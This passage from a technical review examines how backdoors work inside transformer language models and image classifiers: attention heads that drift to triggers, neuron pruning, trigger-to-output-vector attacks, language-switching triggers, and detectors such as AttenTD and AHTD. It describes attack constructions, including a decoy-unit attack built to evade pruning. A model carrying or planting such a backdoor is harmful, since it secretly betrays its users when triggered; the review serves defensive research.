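|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | +2.17 | +22.29 | +6.04 | +30.81 | 96.82% | 66% |
| SST-2 | +0.10 | +15.00 | +1.82 | +23.15 | 99.99% | 77% |
| Yelp | +2.13 | +21.60 | +6.95 | +32.02 | 99.02% | 67% |
| Amazon | +2.78 | +16.53 | +8.06 | +21.67 | 100% | 78% |

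Removing the separator heads alone produces 65 to 76 percent of the total gain. Lyu and colleagues had expected semantic heads to matter more in a sentiment task, and they suggest that separator heads have a larger effect because there are more of them. Their number is only part of the explanation, because on IMDB the gain is also larger per head, at about 1.6 points for each separator head compared with 0.9 for each non-semantic head and 0.4 for each semantic head. Heads also had to drift in more sentences to qualify as separator heads, so they may respond to the trigger more reliably.

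Even with every drifting head removed, about two thirds of the triggered inputs on IMDB and Yelp, and more than three quarters on SST-2 and Amazon, still receive the attacker's label. These results do not establish that drifting is the "main cause" of the wrong labels, which is what the paper says the experiment was meant to validate.

The remaining gain might not be due to the trigger at all. A model damaged enough to guess at random would be right on half of the triggered inputs, a gain of 47 to 50 points. The average IMDB model had about 26 drifting heads, mostly in the last three layers, which contain only 24 heads in total. Removing that much of the final layers could easily disrupt ordinary classification too, but the experiment measured accuracy only on triggered inputs.

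However, removing heads can underestimate their normal contribution. If several heads carry the same information, the remaining ones may compensate for those removed. Heads just below the threshold for drifting may also carry the trigger's influence. Drifting heads may therefore account for most of the trigger's effect in the intact model, but this experiment cannot show that they do.

### Disabling the hijacking heads

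Lyu and colleagues also measured clean accuracy when they disabled the hijacking heads, which concentrate on the trigger regardless of where they focus in the clean input. They set all the parameters related to each such head to zero, from the attention stage to the end of its layer. In the BERT models, the attack success rate fell by about 27 points and clean accuracy by about 20. The attack still worked on roughly 70 percent of triggered inputs, so the paper's statement that the backdoor no longer works is too strong.

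The loss of clean accuracy matters because a damaged model makes mistakes of every kind, and with two labels, a mistake on a triggered input is often the correct answer. Suppose that disabling the heads makes the model guess at random on some share q of all inputs and leaves it unchanged on the rest. On IMDB, clean accuracy was 90.31 percent and fell by 20.16 points, so

q = 20.16 / (90.31 − 50) = 0.50

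The same amount of guessing would lower the attack success rate by 0.50 × (96.82 − 50), or 23.4 points. The rate actually fell by 27.2 points, so general damage could account for most of the drop. The next table gives the same calculation for the other datasets, using a random-guessing rate of 10 percent for the image models because they have ten classes.

| Data | Fall in clean accuracy | Fall in attack success expected from general damage | Observed fall in attack success |
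|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (text) | 20.2 | 23.4 | 27.2 |
| Yelp (text) | 19.3 | 20.3 | 27.3 |
| SST-2 (text) | 22.0 | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| MNIST (images) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 68.2 |

The evidence from the image models is much stronger. Disabling their hijacking heads cut the attack's success by more than half and barely affected ordinary classification. In the text models, only 3 to 7 points of the fall in attack success could be specific to the backdoor.

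This calculation assumes that the damage affects clean and triggered inputs equally, which may be wrong. A rare trigger is probably a stronger signal than the mixed evidence in a review, so it might withstand damage better. In that case, general damage would explain less of the fall in attack success.

A control with randomly chosen heads would help to show whether the hijacking heads have a special role in the backdoor. The researchers could disable the same number of other heads in the same layers, since late layers may matter more to the prediction, and compare the changes in attack success and clean accuracy. If removing random heads reduced clean accuracy by 20 points and attack success by only 5, the hijacking heads would have a special role. If attack success fell by 25 points, they would not. Neither of the 2022 papers describes such a control for its removal experiment.

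*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* summarises a 2019 finding by Michel and colleagues that heads in clean models contribute unequally, and that pruning the unimportant ones does little harm. Removing a random set of heads might therefore have much less effect than removing the hijacking heads. But the classifier may also need the hijacking heads to process ordinary sentiment words, in which case removing them would damage both the backdoor and normal classification.

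### Gentler interventions and feed-forward layers

A researcher can also stop a head from concentrating its attention without removing the head. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) does this in language models by multiplying the query and key matrices by a very small number. The attention scores become almost equal, so the softmax gives every available token nearly the same weight. The head still passes on information, but it can no longer concentrate on the trigger.

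Doing this to individual heads in the layers most important to the backdoor lowered attack success by 38.2 to 60.2 percent, depending on the trigger. This tests the role of concentration more directly than setting a head to zero does. However, the paper's defence adds known backdoors to a model so that unknown ones cluster with them, and a single head may matter more in such a model than in an ordinary backdoored one.

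Components other than attention heads are also involved. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) replaced the output of individual components with their average output in a text-generating model with 355 million parameters. Feed-forward stages in the early layers mattered most. Replacing one of them lowered the attack success rate from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19, though replacing components in the first layer also made the model's text incoherent. The backdoor was weak to begin with, so this is limited evidence about classifiers in which the attack almost always works.

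Some evidence comes from the opposite intervention. Lyu reports that training a model to attend more strongly to the trigger makes the backdoor more effective.

### Triggers that switch the output language

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* used a more controlled intervention. It studied Gaperon, a family of text-generating models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

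The researchers added either the real trigger or a fake one to 1,000 English passages. The fake triggers were also Latin phrases, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger. They ran the model on a passage with a fake trigger, but replaced one head's output with its average output for real triggers. They then measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of the French or German continuation. A large increase means that the head carries information about the trigger. Because both versions contain an odd Latin phrase, the increase cannot come just from inserting something unusual.

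They also replaced the vectors at each layer and token position to find where the model first represents the trigger. In most cases, this information came together at the trigger's last token, between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the layers. In the 24-billion-parameter model, this happened within the first four to seven layers. For the German trigger in the smallest model, however, the information appeared first at an intermediate token and reached the last one only around layer 12.

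The heads with the largest effects were mostly in the upper layers. To see whether they had another function, the researchers repeated the test without triggers and compared passages written in English with passages in French, German, Italian or Spanish. This identified the heads that normally carry the output language. They then compared the ten most important heads for each trigger with the ten most important for each language, using the Jaccard index:

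J = (heads in both sets) / (heads in at least one set)

For a trigger and its own language, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43. Each set had ten heads, so the two sets shared between three and six, whereas randomly chosen sets would have an expected index below 0.01. The backdoor evidently uses heads already needed for choosing a language. If something similar happens in sentiment classifiers, we should expect some loss of clean accuracy even when the removed heads do carry the trigger's effect.

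This study did compare removing the shared heads with removing the same number of random heads. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. For German, removing the shared heads raised perplexity more at all three model sizes. For French, the difference was close to zero in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models, even though the patching experiment had found heads that carried the French trigger. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French. So removing a head that carries the trigger's signal may have little effect.

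### Early recognition and late concentration

Attention in BERT's later layers could concentrate on the trigger because early layers have already recognized it. Early layers could combine the pieces of a trigger and change the vector at its position. Later heads compute their keys from that vector, so the altered key could match the queries of many other tokens. Those tokens would then give the trigger most of their attention and receive its value vector, which pushes the [CLS] token towards the attacker's label.

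Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced similar steps in the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. The middle layers then carry this information in a form that a classifier trained to recognise French in the model's vectors mostly labels as English. The final layer's feed-forward stage turns it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62 percent of the measured effect.

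No early head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25 percent. In these layers, the average attention from the last position to any earlier trigger token peaks at only 0.10 to 0.12. Individual heads may concentrate more than the average, but the result suggests that the model can combine the trigger tokens through many small amounts of attention. A search for heads with strongly concentrated attention could miss this step.

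The two Gaperon studies differ on some components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found heads in layers 27 and 30 that affected the French output, while Kulumba and colleagues found the largest attention effect in layer 17, though that effect was unstable across prompts. Their different methods may explain this. The earlier study compared real triggers with fake ones, and the later one mainly replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise.

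Kulumba and colleagues show that this choice can greatly affect the results. The noise produced garbled text in six of ten test cases, so they repeated some of the measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Restoring the original vector at the last position in layer 3 recovered 1 percent of the trigger's effect with noise and 47 percent with common words. The results for later layers were similar under both methods. Setting whole heads to zero in BERT may likewise put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which would make the resulting errors hard to interpret.

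The proposed sequence for BERT remains a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by patching. They would run a backdoored classifier on a review containing a harmless inserted word, then replace that word's early-layer vector with the trigger's vector from another run. If the late heads' attention shifted to that position and the label changed, the early representation would be enough to cause both. They could then restore the late heads' normal attention and see whether the label changed back.

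## Neurons that respond to the trigger

Disabling attention heads in BERT left most of the backdoor working, so part of it may lie in individual neurons. The idea that a backdoor has its own neurons comes from work on image classifiers.

### Inactive units in image and speech models

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied backdoors in three convolutional networks, used for face recognition, speech recognition and traffic-sign recognition. A particular pair of sunglasses made the face network identify any wearer as one target person. A noise pattern changed the digit that the speech network recognized, and a Post-it note on a traffic sign made the third network misclassify the sign. Gu and colleagues had earlier found that triggered inputs activate units that are inactive on clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in the face and speech networks. They reasoned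 that the backdoor used spare capacity in the networks.

If that is right, a defender can remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer, and removes units one at a time, starting with the least active. Liu and colleagues stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4 percent. By then, attack success had fallen from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for speech and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs.

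However, attack success dropped sharply only after 68 to 82 percent of the layer's units had been removed. Many of the units removed before that point responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Selecting units by low activation on clean inputs therefore yields many candidates, and the backdoor units may be a small fraction of them.

Liu and colleagues also built an attack that defeats this defence. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its inactive units, trains the backdoor into the units that remain, and then puts the removed units back as decoys. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, clean and triggered inputs activated the same 3 to 15 percent of units in the last convolutional layer. In the face network, pruning did not lower attack success until clean accuracy was below 23 percent. A backdoor can therefore work through the same units that clean inputs activate, either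 by suppressing them or by activating them more strongly.

### Stimulating one unit at a time

A unit can respond strongly to the trigger without affecting the label. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) therefore started from the effect on the output. Their method, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), runs an image classifier on a clean image, varies one unit in a layer while holding the others at their observed values, and records how the model's score for each label changes. In the paper's illustration, raising a unit's activation from 20, its value on a clean image, to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the label.

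For each unit and label, ABS calculates

elevation = minimum over images of (highest score reached for the label − original score)

ABS uses the minimum because a trigger should work on every image. It leaves out images that already belong to the label. It then ranks units by the gap between their largest and second-largest elevations. Suppose one unit raises "car" by 1.1 and the next-highest label by 0.2, while another raises "car" by 1.3 and "truck" by 1.2. The gaps are 0.9 and 0.1, so ABS ranks the first unit higher even though its largest elevation is smaller. The second unit probably represents something that cars and trucks share, such as wheels.

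An ordinary unit can also favour one label, for instance because it detects a feature unique to that class. ABS therefore tries to construct an image pattern that activates the candidate unit and changes the labels the model predicts for other images. It reports a backdoor only if this succeeds. On 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, it detected over 90 percent of the backdoors in most settings with one clean image per label.

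ABS assumes that stimulating one unit is enough to raise the target label's score. Liu and colleagues state this assumption and note that newer attacks may violate it. ABS could be extended to groups of units, but a layer with 3,072 units has about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples.

### What changes in a transformer

In the 2018 study, a "neuron" is a whole output channel of a convolutional layer. A feed-forward unit in BERT has a separate activation for every token, so a researcher has to choose where to measure it. If a unit's activation is 5 at the trigger and 0 at the other 99 tokens, its average over the text is 0.05. A defender who ranks units by average activation could easily overlook it.

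BERT and the convolutional networks also use different activation functions. The convolutional networks mostly use ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for negative inputs. If a unit outputs zero on every clean input, training on clean inputs can't change its incoming weights. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why fine-tuning alone lowered attack success only from 77 to 43.5 percent in the speech network and from 99.1 to 92.1 percent in the traffic-sign network. The explanation does not fit the face network, where fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. BERT uses GELU, a smooth function that gives small negative outputs for moderately negative inputs. The output of an inactive unit in BERT is therefore usually close to zero but not exactly zero, and fine-tuning can still change the unit's incoming weights a little.

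Triggers are harder to reconstruct in text than in images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue University dissertation, uses unit stimulation to reconstruct triggers but a different method for language models. It converts the model into a form that allows gradual changes, estimates how likely each word is to be part of a trigger, and tests whether the model is unusually good at recognising the likely words. Because this method searches over words, it doesn't depend on finding one compromised unit.

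### Three meanings of "neuron"

Papers on transformers use "neuron" for three things. One is a feed-forward unit, which is an intermediate value in a layer's feed-forward stage. The base version of BERT has 3,072 of these units in each of its twelve layers, or 36,864 in total. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) removed these units in their pruning test in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*.

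A coordinate of a hidden state is one of the 768 numbers in a token's vector after a layer. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures these coordinates to detect triggered texts. In its pruning test, *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) removes closely related numbers, the 768 outputs that each attention or feed-forward stage adds to a token's vector.

The classifier receives the [CLS] output as 768 numbers, called coordinates. *Red Alarm* calls its attack "neuron-level" because the attack sets these numbers to fixed values whenever a trigger is present. Shen and colleagues' attack also sets them to fixed values when it sees a trigger.

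Any claim that a backdoor occupies only a few neurons depends on whether "neuron" means a feed-forward unit or a hidden-state coordinate. GELU acts on each feed-forward unit separately, which gives individual units a distinct role. Hidden-state coordinates are not separated in this way. The next stage takes weighted sums of all 768 coordinates, so it can detect a signal spread thinly over all of them as easily as a signal in one.

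### A sensitivity score

To say how strongly a unit responds to the trigger, we can compare the change in its activation with its normal variation:

sensitivity = (mean on triggered inputs − mean on clean inputs) / standard deviation on clean inputs

If a unit's mean activation is 0.1 on clean inputs and 2.1 on triggered ones, and its standard deviation on clean inputs is 0.2, its sensitivity is (2.1 − 0.1)/0.2 = 10. Almost no clean text would activate it as strongly as the average triggered input does.

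Removing this unit may still change nothing. Suppose two other units respond in the same way, and the model gives the attacker's label whenever the three activations add up to more than 2. A triggered text produces a total of 6.3. The total is 4.2 without the first unit and 2.1 without the first two, so the attack fails only when all three are removed. A researcher who removed each unit in turn and restored it before testing the next would conclude that none of them mattered.

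The score can also exaggerate a unit's importance. A unit with a clean mean of 0, a standard deviation of 0.001 and a triggered mean of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 20, but such a small activation may have no effect on the label. A unit that responds to any rare word would score highly for "cf" even in a clean model. Researchers can check for this by inserting a harmless rare word and recalculating the score.

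A defender cannot calculate the score without the trigger. The pruning defences instead remove units with low activation on clean inputs. This is a different property, because a unit can be inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, or respond to both.

### Triggers tied to chosen output vectors

Most attacks tie a trigger to a label, but the two 2021 attacks tie it to an output vector in a pre-trained model, before anyone knows what task the model will perform. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT simultaneously on its usual pre-training task and on texts containing one of six rare symbols, such as "≡" or "⊗". Each symbol had its own fixed vector, and the training pushed the output for any text containing the symbol towards that vector. A user who later adds a classifier and fine-tunes the model gets a backdoor because the classifier assigns some label to each vector. The attacker can't choose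 which label, so the attack uses several triggers with vectors far apart, in the hope that every label will have at least one trigger that leads to it.

In models fine-tuned for sentiment, toxicity or spam detection, the best trigger for each label succeeded on 91.9 to 100 percent of texts. The backdoored model classified 93.2 percent of clean film reviews correctly, compared with 93.6 percent for an ordinary BERT.

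Shen and colleagues use a similar method but keep a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. On clean texts, they train the backdoored model to match the copy's output for every token. On triggered texts, they train it to match the copy for every token except [CLS], whose output should equal the attacker's vector. With V as this vector, Tᵢ as the backdoored model's output for token i and Tᵢ′ as the copy's output, the training loss on a triggered text is

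loss = MSE(T_[CLS], V) + Σ MSE(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′), summed over the other tokens

MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors.

Their usual scheme divides the 768 coordinates into eight blocks of 96 and uses nine triggers. The first trigger sets every coordinate to −1. The next sets the first block to +1 and the rest to −1, and so on until the last trigger sets every coordinate to +1. Each trigger therefore controls the whole [CLS] output. We would expect hundreds of trigger-sensitive coordinates there because the attacker chose a target value for every coordinate, so counting them doesn't show how many units inside the model produce the vector.

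### Two pruning tests with different results

Zhang and colleagues tried three defences on their backdoored BERT. The first replaced the pooler, a small layer between the final [CLS] vector and the classifier, with a randomly initialised one. The second, distillation, fine-tuned the model on clean texts while a second model guided its attention. The third removed the 10 to 60 percent of stage outputs that were least active on clean texts, then fine-tuned the model again. The table shows attack success for each of the two target labels.

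| Defence | Sentiment (positive / negative) | Toxicity (yes / no) | Spam (yes / no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 93.0% | 99.9 / 91.9% | 99.2 / 92.5% |
| New pooler | 58.0 / 7.2% | 26.6 / 75.9% | 26.7 / 1.9% |
| Distillation | 100 / 99.7% | 10.7 / 62.6% | 100 / 98.6% |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 8.7 / 12.5% | 9.3 / 44.6% | 2.1 / 2.0% |

Pruning worked best overall and reduced clean performance by at most 1.2 points. Several of the remaining rates probably reflect ordinary classification mistakes. The experiment did not test extra fine-tuning alone, but distillation also involves further training on clean texts, and it left the sentiment and spam backdoors intact. Pruning itself therefore seems to have caused most of the drop in the rates for those two tasks. For toxicity, further training may account for much of the drop.

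The fall in attack success with the new pooler suggests that the [CLS] vectors of triggered texts still varied and that the old pooler helped to make them uniform. If the encoder (the stack of transformer layers) had produced the same [CLS] vector for every triggered text, the new pooler would also have given the same output for all of them, and the trigger would still have led to a single label. The fall is little evidence about which of the twelve transformer layers recognise the trigger, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they infer from these results that BERT stores the backdoor mainly in its top layers.

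Shen and colleagues' pruning test had a very different result. They removed feed-forward units in order of their activation on clean texts and measured how many copies of each trigger were needed to change a label. For most triggers, this number stayed the same until they had removed about 30 percent of the units. By then, clean accuracy had fallen from 98.35 to 89.45 percent. Removing half the units lowered accuracy to 65 percent, but the triggers "serendipity" and "Descartes" still worked. Results at that stage are weaker evidence, because a badly damaged classifier may give many texts the same label with or without a trigger.

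They conclude that lightly pruning inactive units harms clean accuracy without weakening the triggers, but they propose no mechanism. In arguing that their attack would evade ABS, they remark that a single neuron has little effect on the output, but they report no test of ABS.

One plausible explanation is that the backdoor uses units that ordinary text also activates, as in the attack that Liu and colleagues designed to resist pruning. Clean accuracy also fell, so even the least active 30 percent of units contributed to ordinary classification. In the image and speech networks, by contrast, pruning more than two thirds of a layer did little harm. If the units that look inactive are not spare, the original reason for expecting a backdoor in them is much weaker.

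Several differences could explain why pruning worked in one study and not in the other. The two groups removed different components. Zhang and colleagues chose the best pruning ratio for each dataset, and only they describe retraining the model after pruning. Their triggers may also have been easier to remove. When Shen and colleagues tested the backdoored BERT that Zhang and colleagues had published, the six triggers worked on an average of 31.0 percent of texts, although "≡" reached 98.7 percent. With Shen and colleagues' own method, the same symbols averaged 78.3 percent. Applying both pruning procedures to the same model would show which of these differences matters.

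### Embeddings and the combination of trigger pieces

Shen and colleagues also tested whether their backdoor was in the word embeddings or in the encoder. They built two hybrid models, each with the embeddings of one model and the encoder of the other. They compared the outputs on 200 triggered texts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

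Combining clean embeddings with the backdoored encoder gave outputs with a similarity of 1.00 to those of the full backdoored model. Combining backdoored embeddings with the clean encoder gave outputs with a similarity of −0.02 to the backdoored model's and 0.97 to the clean model's. The backdoor was therefore in the encoder. The same swap would give the opposite result for the embedding attack mentioned earlier, which alters only the trigger word's embedding. Both attacks use an inserted word, so the type of trigger does not determine which part of the model the attacker changes.

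A unit in the encoder may need more than one token to detect the trigger. BERT's tokeniser splits the trigger "uw" into "u" and "##w". In an example sentence, "u" attended to "##w" in the first three layers of the backdoored model, and [CLS] attended strongly to "u" in layers 7 to 12. Shen and colleagues found that inserting "u" alone never produced the attacker's vector, however many copies they used. The model therefore has to combine the two pieces, and a unit that responds to every "u" is not enough. The attention pattern also fits the suggestion that early layers recognise a trigger and later heads concentrate on it, though it comes from a single sentence.

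### Replacing whole feed-forward stages

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel studied toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters, in addition to their text generator with 355 million parameters. The toy models learned sequences of words without grammar, in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. In 3 percent of the training sequences, a positive trigger word switched the sequence to negative words.

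After the first layer, the trigger's hidden states formed a cluster separate from the other positive words. Lamparth and Reuel then replaced the output of one stage at a time with that stage's average on inputs without the trigger. They measured the share of negative words among the model's ten most likely next words after a positive word and the trigger. For the unchanged models, this share was 0.35 with only positive and negative words and 0.23 when neutral words were added.

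| Layer | Attention replaced (two / three kinds) | Feed-forward replaced (two / three kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.08 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Replacing any feed-forward stage removed the effect completely. Replacing the first attention stage also removed it, but made the output incoherent. A separate analysis of each stage's contribution to the prediction found that only the feed-forward stages in layers 1 and 3 clearly shifted the prediction towards negative words, layer 1 more than layer 3. The second feed-forward stage is therefore necessary even though it does not clearly favour negative words itself.

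However, the test's design favours feed-forward stages. The trigger was the last word of each two-word input, so the model could predict the next word from the trigger's own position. In a text classifier, attention would also have to carry the signal to the [CLS] token. The toy models could also learn a backdoor with their feed-forward stages frozen, but learning took 50 percent longer and the effect was 60 percent weaker, so backdoors seem easier to learn when the feed-forward stages can be trained.

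To test their account, Lamparth and Reuel replaced a stage with a much simpler operation. They collected its outputs and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those outputs varied most. If a₁ to aᵣ are these directions, each of length 1, and h is the vector entering the stage, the replacement gives

f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ

The term a₁·h measures how far h extends along the first direction, and the researcher chooses the scaling factor σ₁. If a₁·h is 3, the stage adds 6 units in that direction when σ₁ is 2 and 6 units in the opposite direction when σ₁ is −2. Lamparth and Reuel used such replacements to remove, insert and modify backdoors.

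They conclude that the mechanism depends on both the embeddings and early feed-forward stages. They assume that training on poisoned texts changes the trigger's embedding and that a feed-forward stage then maps the changed embedding towards toxic or negative output. Shen and colleagues' swap shows that changed embeddings are not always needed. The replacement experiments suggest that a few directions can carry the backdoor, but a direction may involve every coordinate, and a stage in the larger model has thousands of units, so the backdoor could involve a few active units or many.

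### Sparse autoencoders

Recent work looks for directions as well as individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions, and most of the z's are zero for any given token. Each direction and its z together form a feature. A backdoor signal spread over hundreds of coordinates could appear as one feature that is active only when the trigger is present.

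*LLM Forensics* (2026) applies this method to language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It compares activations and then intervenes on features to separate those that are selective for the trigger from those that control the output. A failed intervention identifies a feature that tracks the trigger without causing the switch. The paper also cites Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that features chosen for their activation patterns do not always steer the output well. Likewise, a high sensitivity score does not show that a neuron or feature controls the output.

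The choice of training data can also limit what a search finds. The classifier that Kulumba and colleagues trained to recognise French mostly missed the trigger's signal in their model's middle layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text may likewise have no separate feature for a rare trigger. Researchers who know the trigger can include it in the training data, but defenders usually don't know what it is.

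### A few neurons or a direction across many

How concentrated a backdoor looks can depend on where we measure it, because the same signal can be spread across a hidden state and concentrated in one feed-forward unit of the next layer. Suppose the trigger shifts each of a hidden state's 768 coordinates by half a standard deviation. Each coordinate then has a sensitivity of only 0.5, so none stands out. If a feed-forward unit in the next layer adds up all the coordinates, with signs that match the shifts, the total shift is 768 × 0.5, or 384 standard deviations of a single coordinate. If the coordinates also vary independently on clean texts, the sum has a standard deviation of √768, or about 27.7 in the same units, so the unit's sensitivity before GELU is about 13.9.

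The best evidence that a few units are dedicated to the backdoor still comes from image models. The success of ABS on those models implies that a single unit was often enough to produce the target label. Even there, an attacker can move the backdoor onto units that clean inputs activate.

The evidence suggests that at least some attacks on transformers encode the trigger as a direction spread over many units. The attacks on pre-trained models are designed to spread the signal over the whole [CLS] output, and one of them still worked after pruning removed nearly a third of the feed-forward units. Zhang and colleagues' pruning result is compatible with more specialised components in the other attack, but they removed up to 60 percent of the stage outputs, far more than a few neurons.

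These experiments don't establish whether the backdoor depends on a few neurons or many in the most common case, a BERT classifier that learned a trigger word from poisoned texts. A direct test would rank the feed-forward units by sensitivity to the trigger, remove the top 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 at once, and compare the results with removing equal numbers of random units from the same layers. If removing ten units made attack success collapse while clean accuracy held, the backdoor would depend on a few neurons. A gradual decline over hundreds of units would suggest that the signal is spread across many.

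## Detecting backdoored models and triggered inputs

A defender who does not know the trigger may need to check whether a downloaded model has a backdoor before using it, and whether a particular input contains the trigger once the model is in use. Detectors for these tasks also provide evidence about the traces backdoors leave. A detector that relied only on attention concentration could succeed only if concentration was common in backdoored models and rare in clean ones. In practice, detectors combine attention with other clues, so high accuracy does not by itself show that attention is a reliable trace.

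### AttenTD's search for triggers

Lyu and colleagues used the drifting heads in backdoored BERT models to build a detector called AttenTD. It needs the model's attention weights and 80 clean sentences from film reviews, 40 positive and 40 negative, but no information about the trigger.

AttenTD first inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into all 80 sentences, so it classifies about 439,000 texts per model. A word that flips the labels of 90 percent of the sentences becomes a candidate trigger. A backdoor with one target label can flip only the 40 sentences of the other class, so AttenTD presumably applies the 90 percent rule to each class separately.

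The trigger may also be a phrase whose individual words do not flip enough labels. AttenTD therefore scores every word as 1 minus the model's average probability for the correct label, and joins the five highest-scoring words into phrases. Suppose one word of a two-word trigger lowers the average probability of the correct label from 0.98 to 0.60, and the other lowers it to 0.70. Their scores are 0.40 and 0.30, compared with about 0.02 for most words. Both would probably be in the top five, so one of the resulting phrases would be the full trigger.

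Finally, AttenTD inserts each candidate again and checks for drifting heads, whose focus moves to the candidate. If it finds them, it reports a backdoor. A word must both flip labels and cause drift to count.

The table shows the share of models that AttenTD and four other detectors classified correctly.

| Detector | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
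| ULP | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Jacobian | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| T-Miner | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| AttenTD | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

About half of the models had a backdoor, so guessing would score roughly 0.5. The other detectors are weak baselines because NC, ULP and Jacobian come from work on image models, and T-Miner mainly suits older networks such as LSTMs. The comparison therefore shows that AttenTD works on these models, but not that using attention is better than other ways of examining BERT.

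### A second detector, AHTD

The hijacking study by Lyu and colleagues introduced a successor, AHTD, which starts with the same 5,486 words and also generates phrases. Its filter is somewhat stricter. A candidate must make the model give the same wrong label to more than 90 percent of the sentences, and the model's average confidence in the correct label must fall below 5 percent. AHTD then looks for hijacking heads, using only the attention on the altered sentences.

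The simpler version of AHTD reports a backdoor if any candidate produces a hijacking head. A second version trains a linear classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier's inputs are the number of hijacking heads, the average attention on the candidate, and how often and how confidently the model is wrong.

The simpler version has the same accuracy as AttenTD on the three text datasets they share: 0.97 on IMDB, 0.95 on SST-2 and 0.94 on Yelp. The trained classifier raises accuracy by one percentage point on IMDB and two on Yelp, but does not improve it on SST-2. The main gain is that AHTD also works on image models, with an accuracy of 0.97 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10.

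### The label search and the attention check

Much of this accuracy could come from the search for words that flip labels, because a neutral word that reverses nine out of ten labels is already strong evidence of a backdoor, whatever the attention heads do. One could test this by skipping the attention check and flagging every model for which the search finds a candidate. Neither paper reports this test, but some of their other results suggest what it would show.

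For the MNIST image models, the search must rule out most clean models before the attention check. A hijacking head appears in 64 percent of clean MNIST models. If the search had found a candidate in every clean model, AHTD would have wrongly flagged about 64 percent of them, and its accuracy could not have exceeded 0.68. Its accuracy was 0.97, so it flagged at most 6 percent. If heads in clean models react to candidates about as often as they do to other patterns, no more than one clean model in ten reached the attention check.

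The researchers also varied α, the share of tokens that must give their largest weight to the candidate. The trained version's accuracy on MNIST stayed at 0.97 for every value from 0.3 to 0.9. This shows robustness, as they say, but it also suggests that the detector may not need the attention criterion much.

The attention check probably matters more for text. Lyu and colleagues note that the search also finds candidates in many clean models, especially phrases in clean BERT models. AttenTD makes this more likely by cutting every text to 16 tokens, while the average IMDB review has more than 200 words. In such a short fragment, a phrase that often occurs in bad reviews may outweigh everything else. The attention check should leave few of these false alarms, since only 8 percent of clean IMDB models and 3 percent of clean Yelp models had a hijacking head in the earlier comparison.

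On SST-2, however, AttenTD's attention check was very loose. In more than four sentences, more than 15 percent of the tokens had to have their largest attention weight on the candidate, which means only three tokens in a text of 16. If each token's largest weight were on a random token, a particular word would receive at least three of the 16 about 7 percent of the time, or in about six of the 80 sentences. Real attention is not random, and the head must also have a focus in the clean sentence. But a model has 96 heads, and a check that random attention could nearly pass is unlikely to exclude many models. The label search probably accounts for most of the 0.95 accuracy on this dataset.

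(Lyu and colleagues again justify the lower threshold by the short SST-2 sentences, which is puzzling if the detector's 80 test sentences came from IMDB, as their description suggests.)

AHTD also seems to flag some backdoored SST-2 models without finding the real trigger. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, an accuracy of 0.95 requires it to catch at least 90 percent of the backdoored ones, even if it never flags a clean model. But when the researchers inserted the real trigger, only 75 percent of the backdoored SST-2 models had a hijacking head. Differences in the test sentences could explain part of this gap. In the other cases, AHTD must have found a head that concentrated on something else, perhaps a phrase that contained the trigger or a similar word. AHTD classified these models correctly, but that does not show that their real triggers attracted attention.

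### Dependence on the word list

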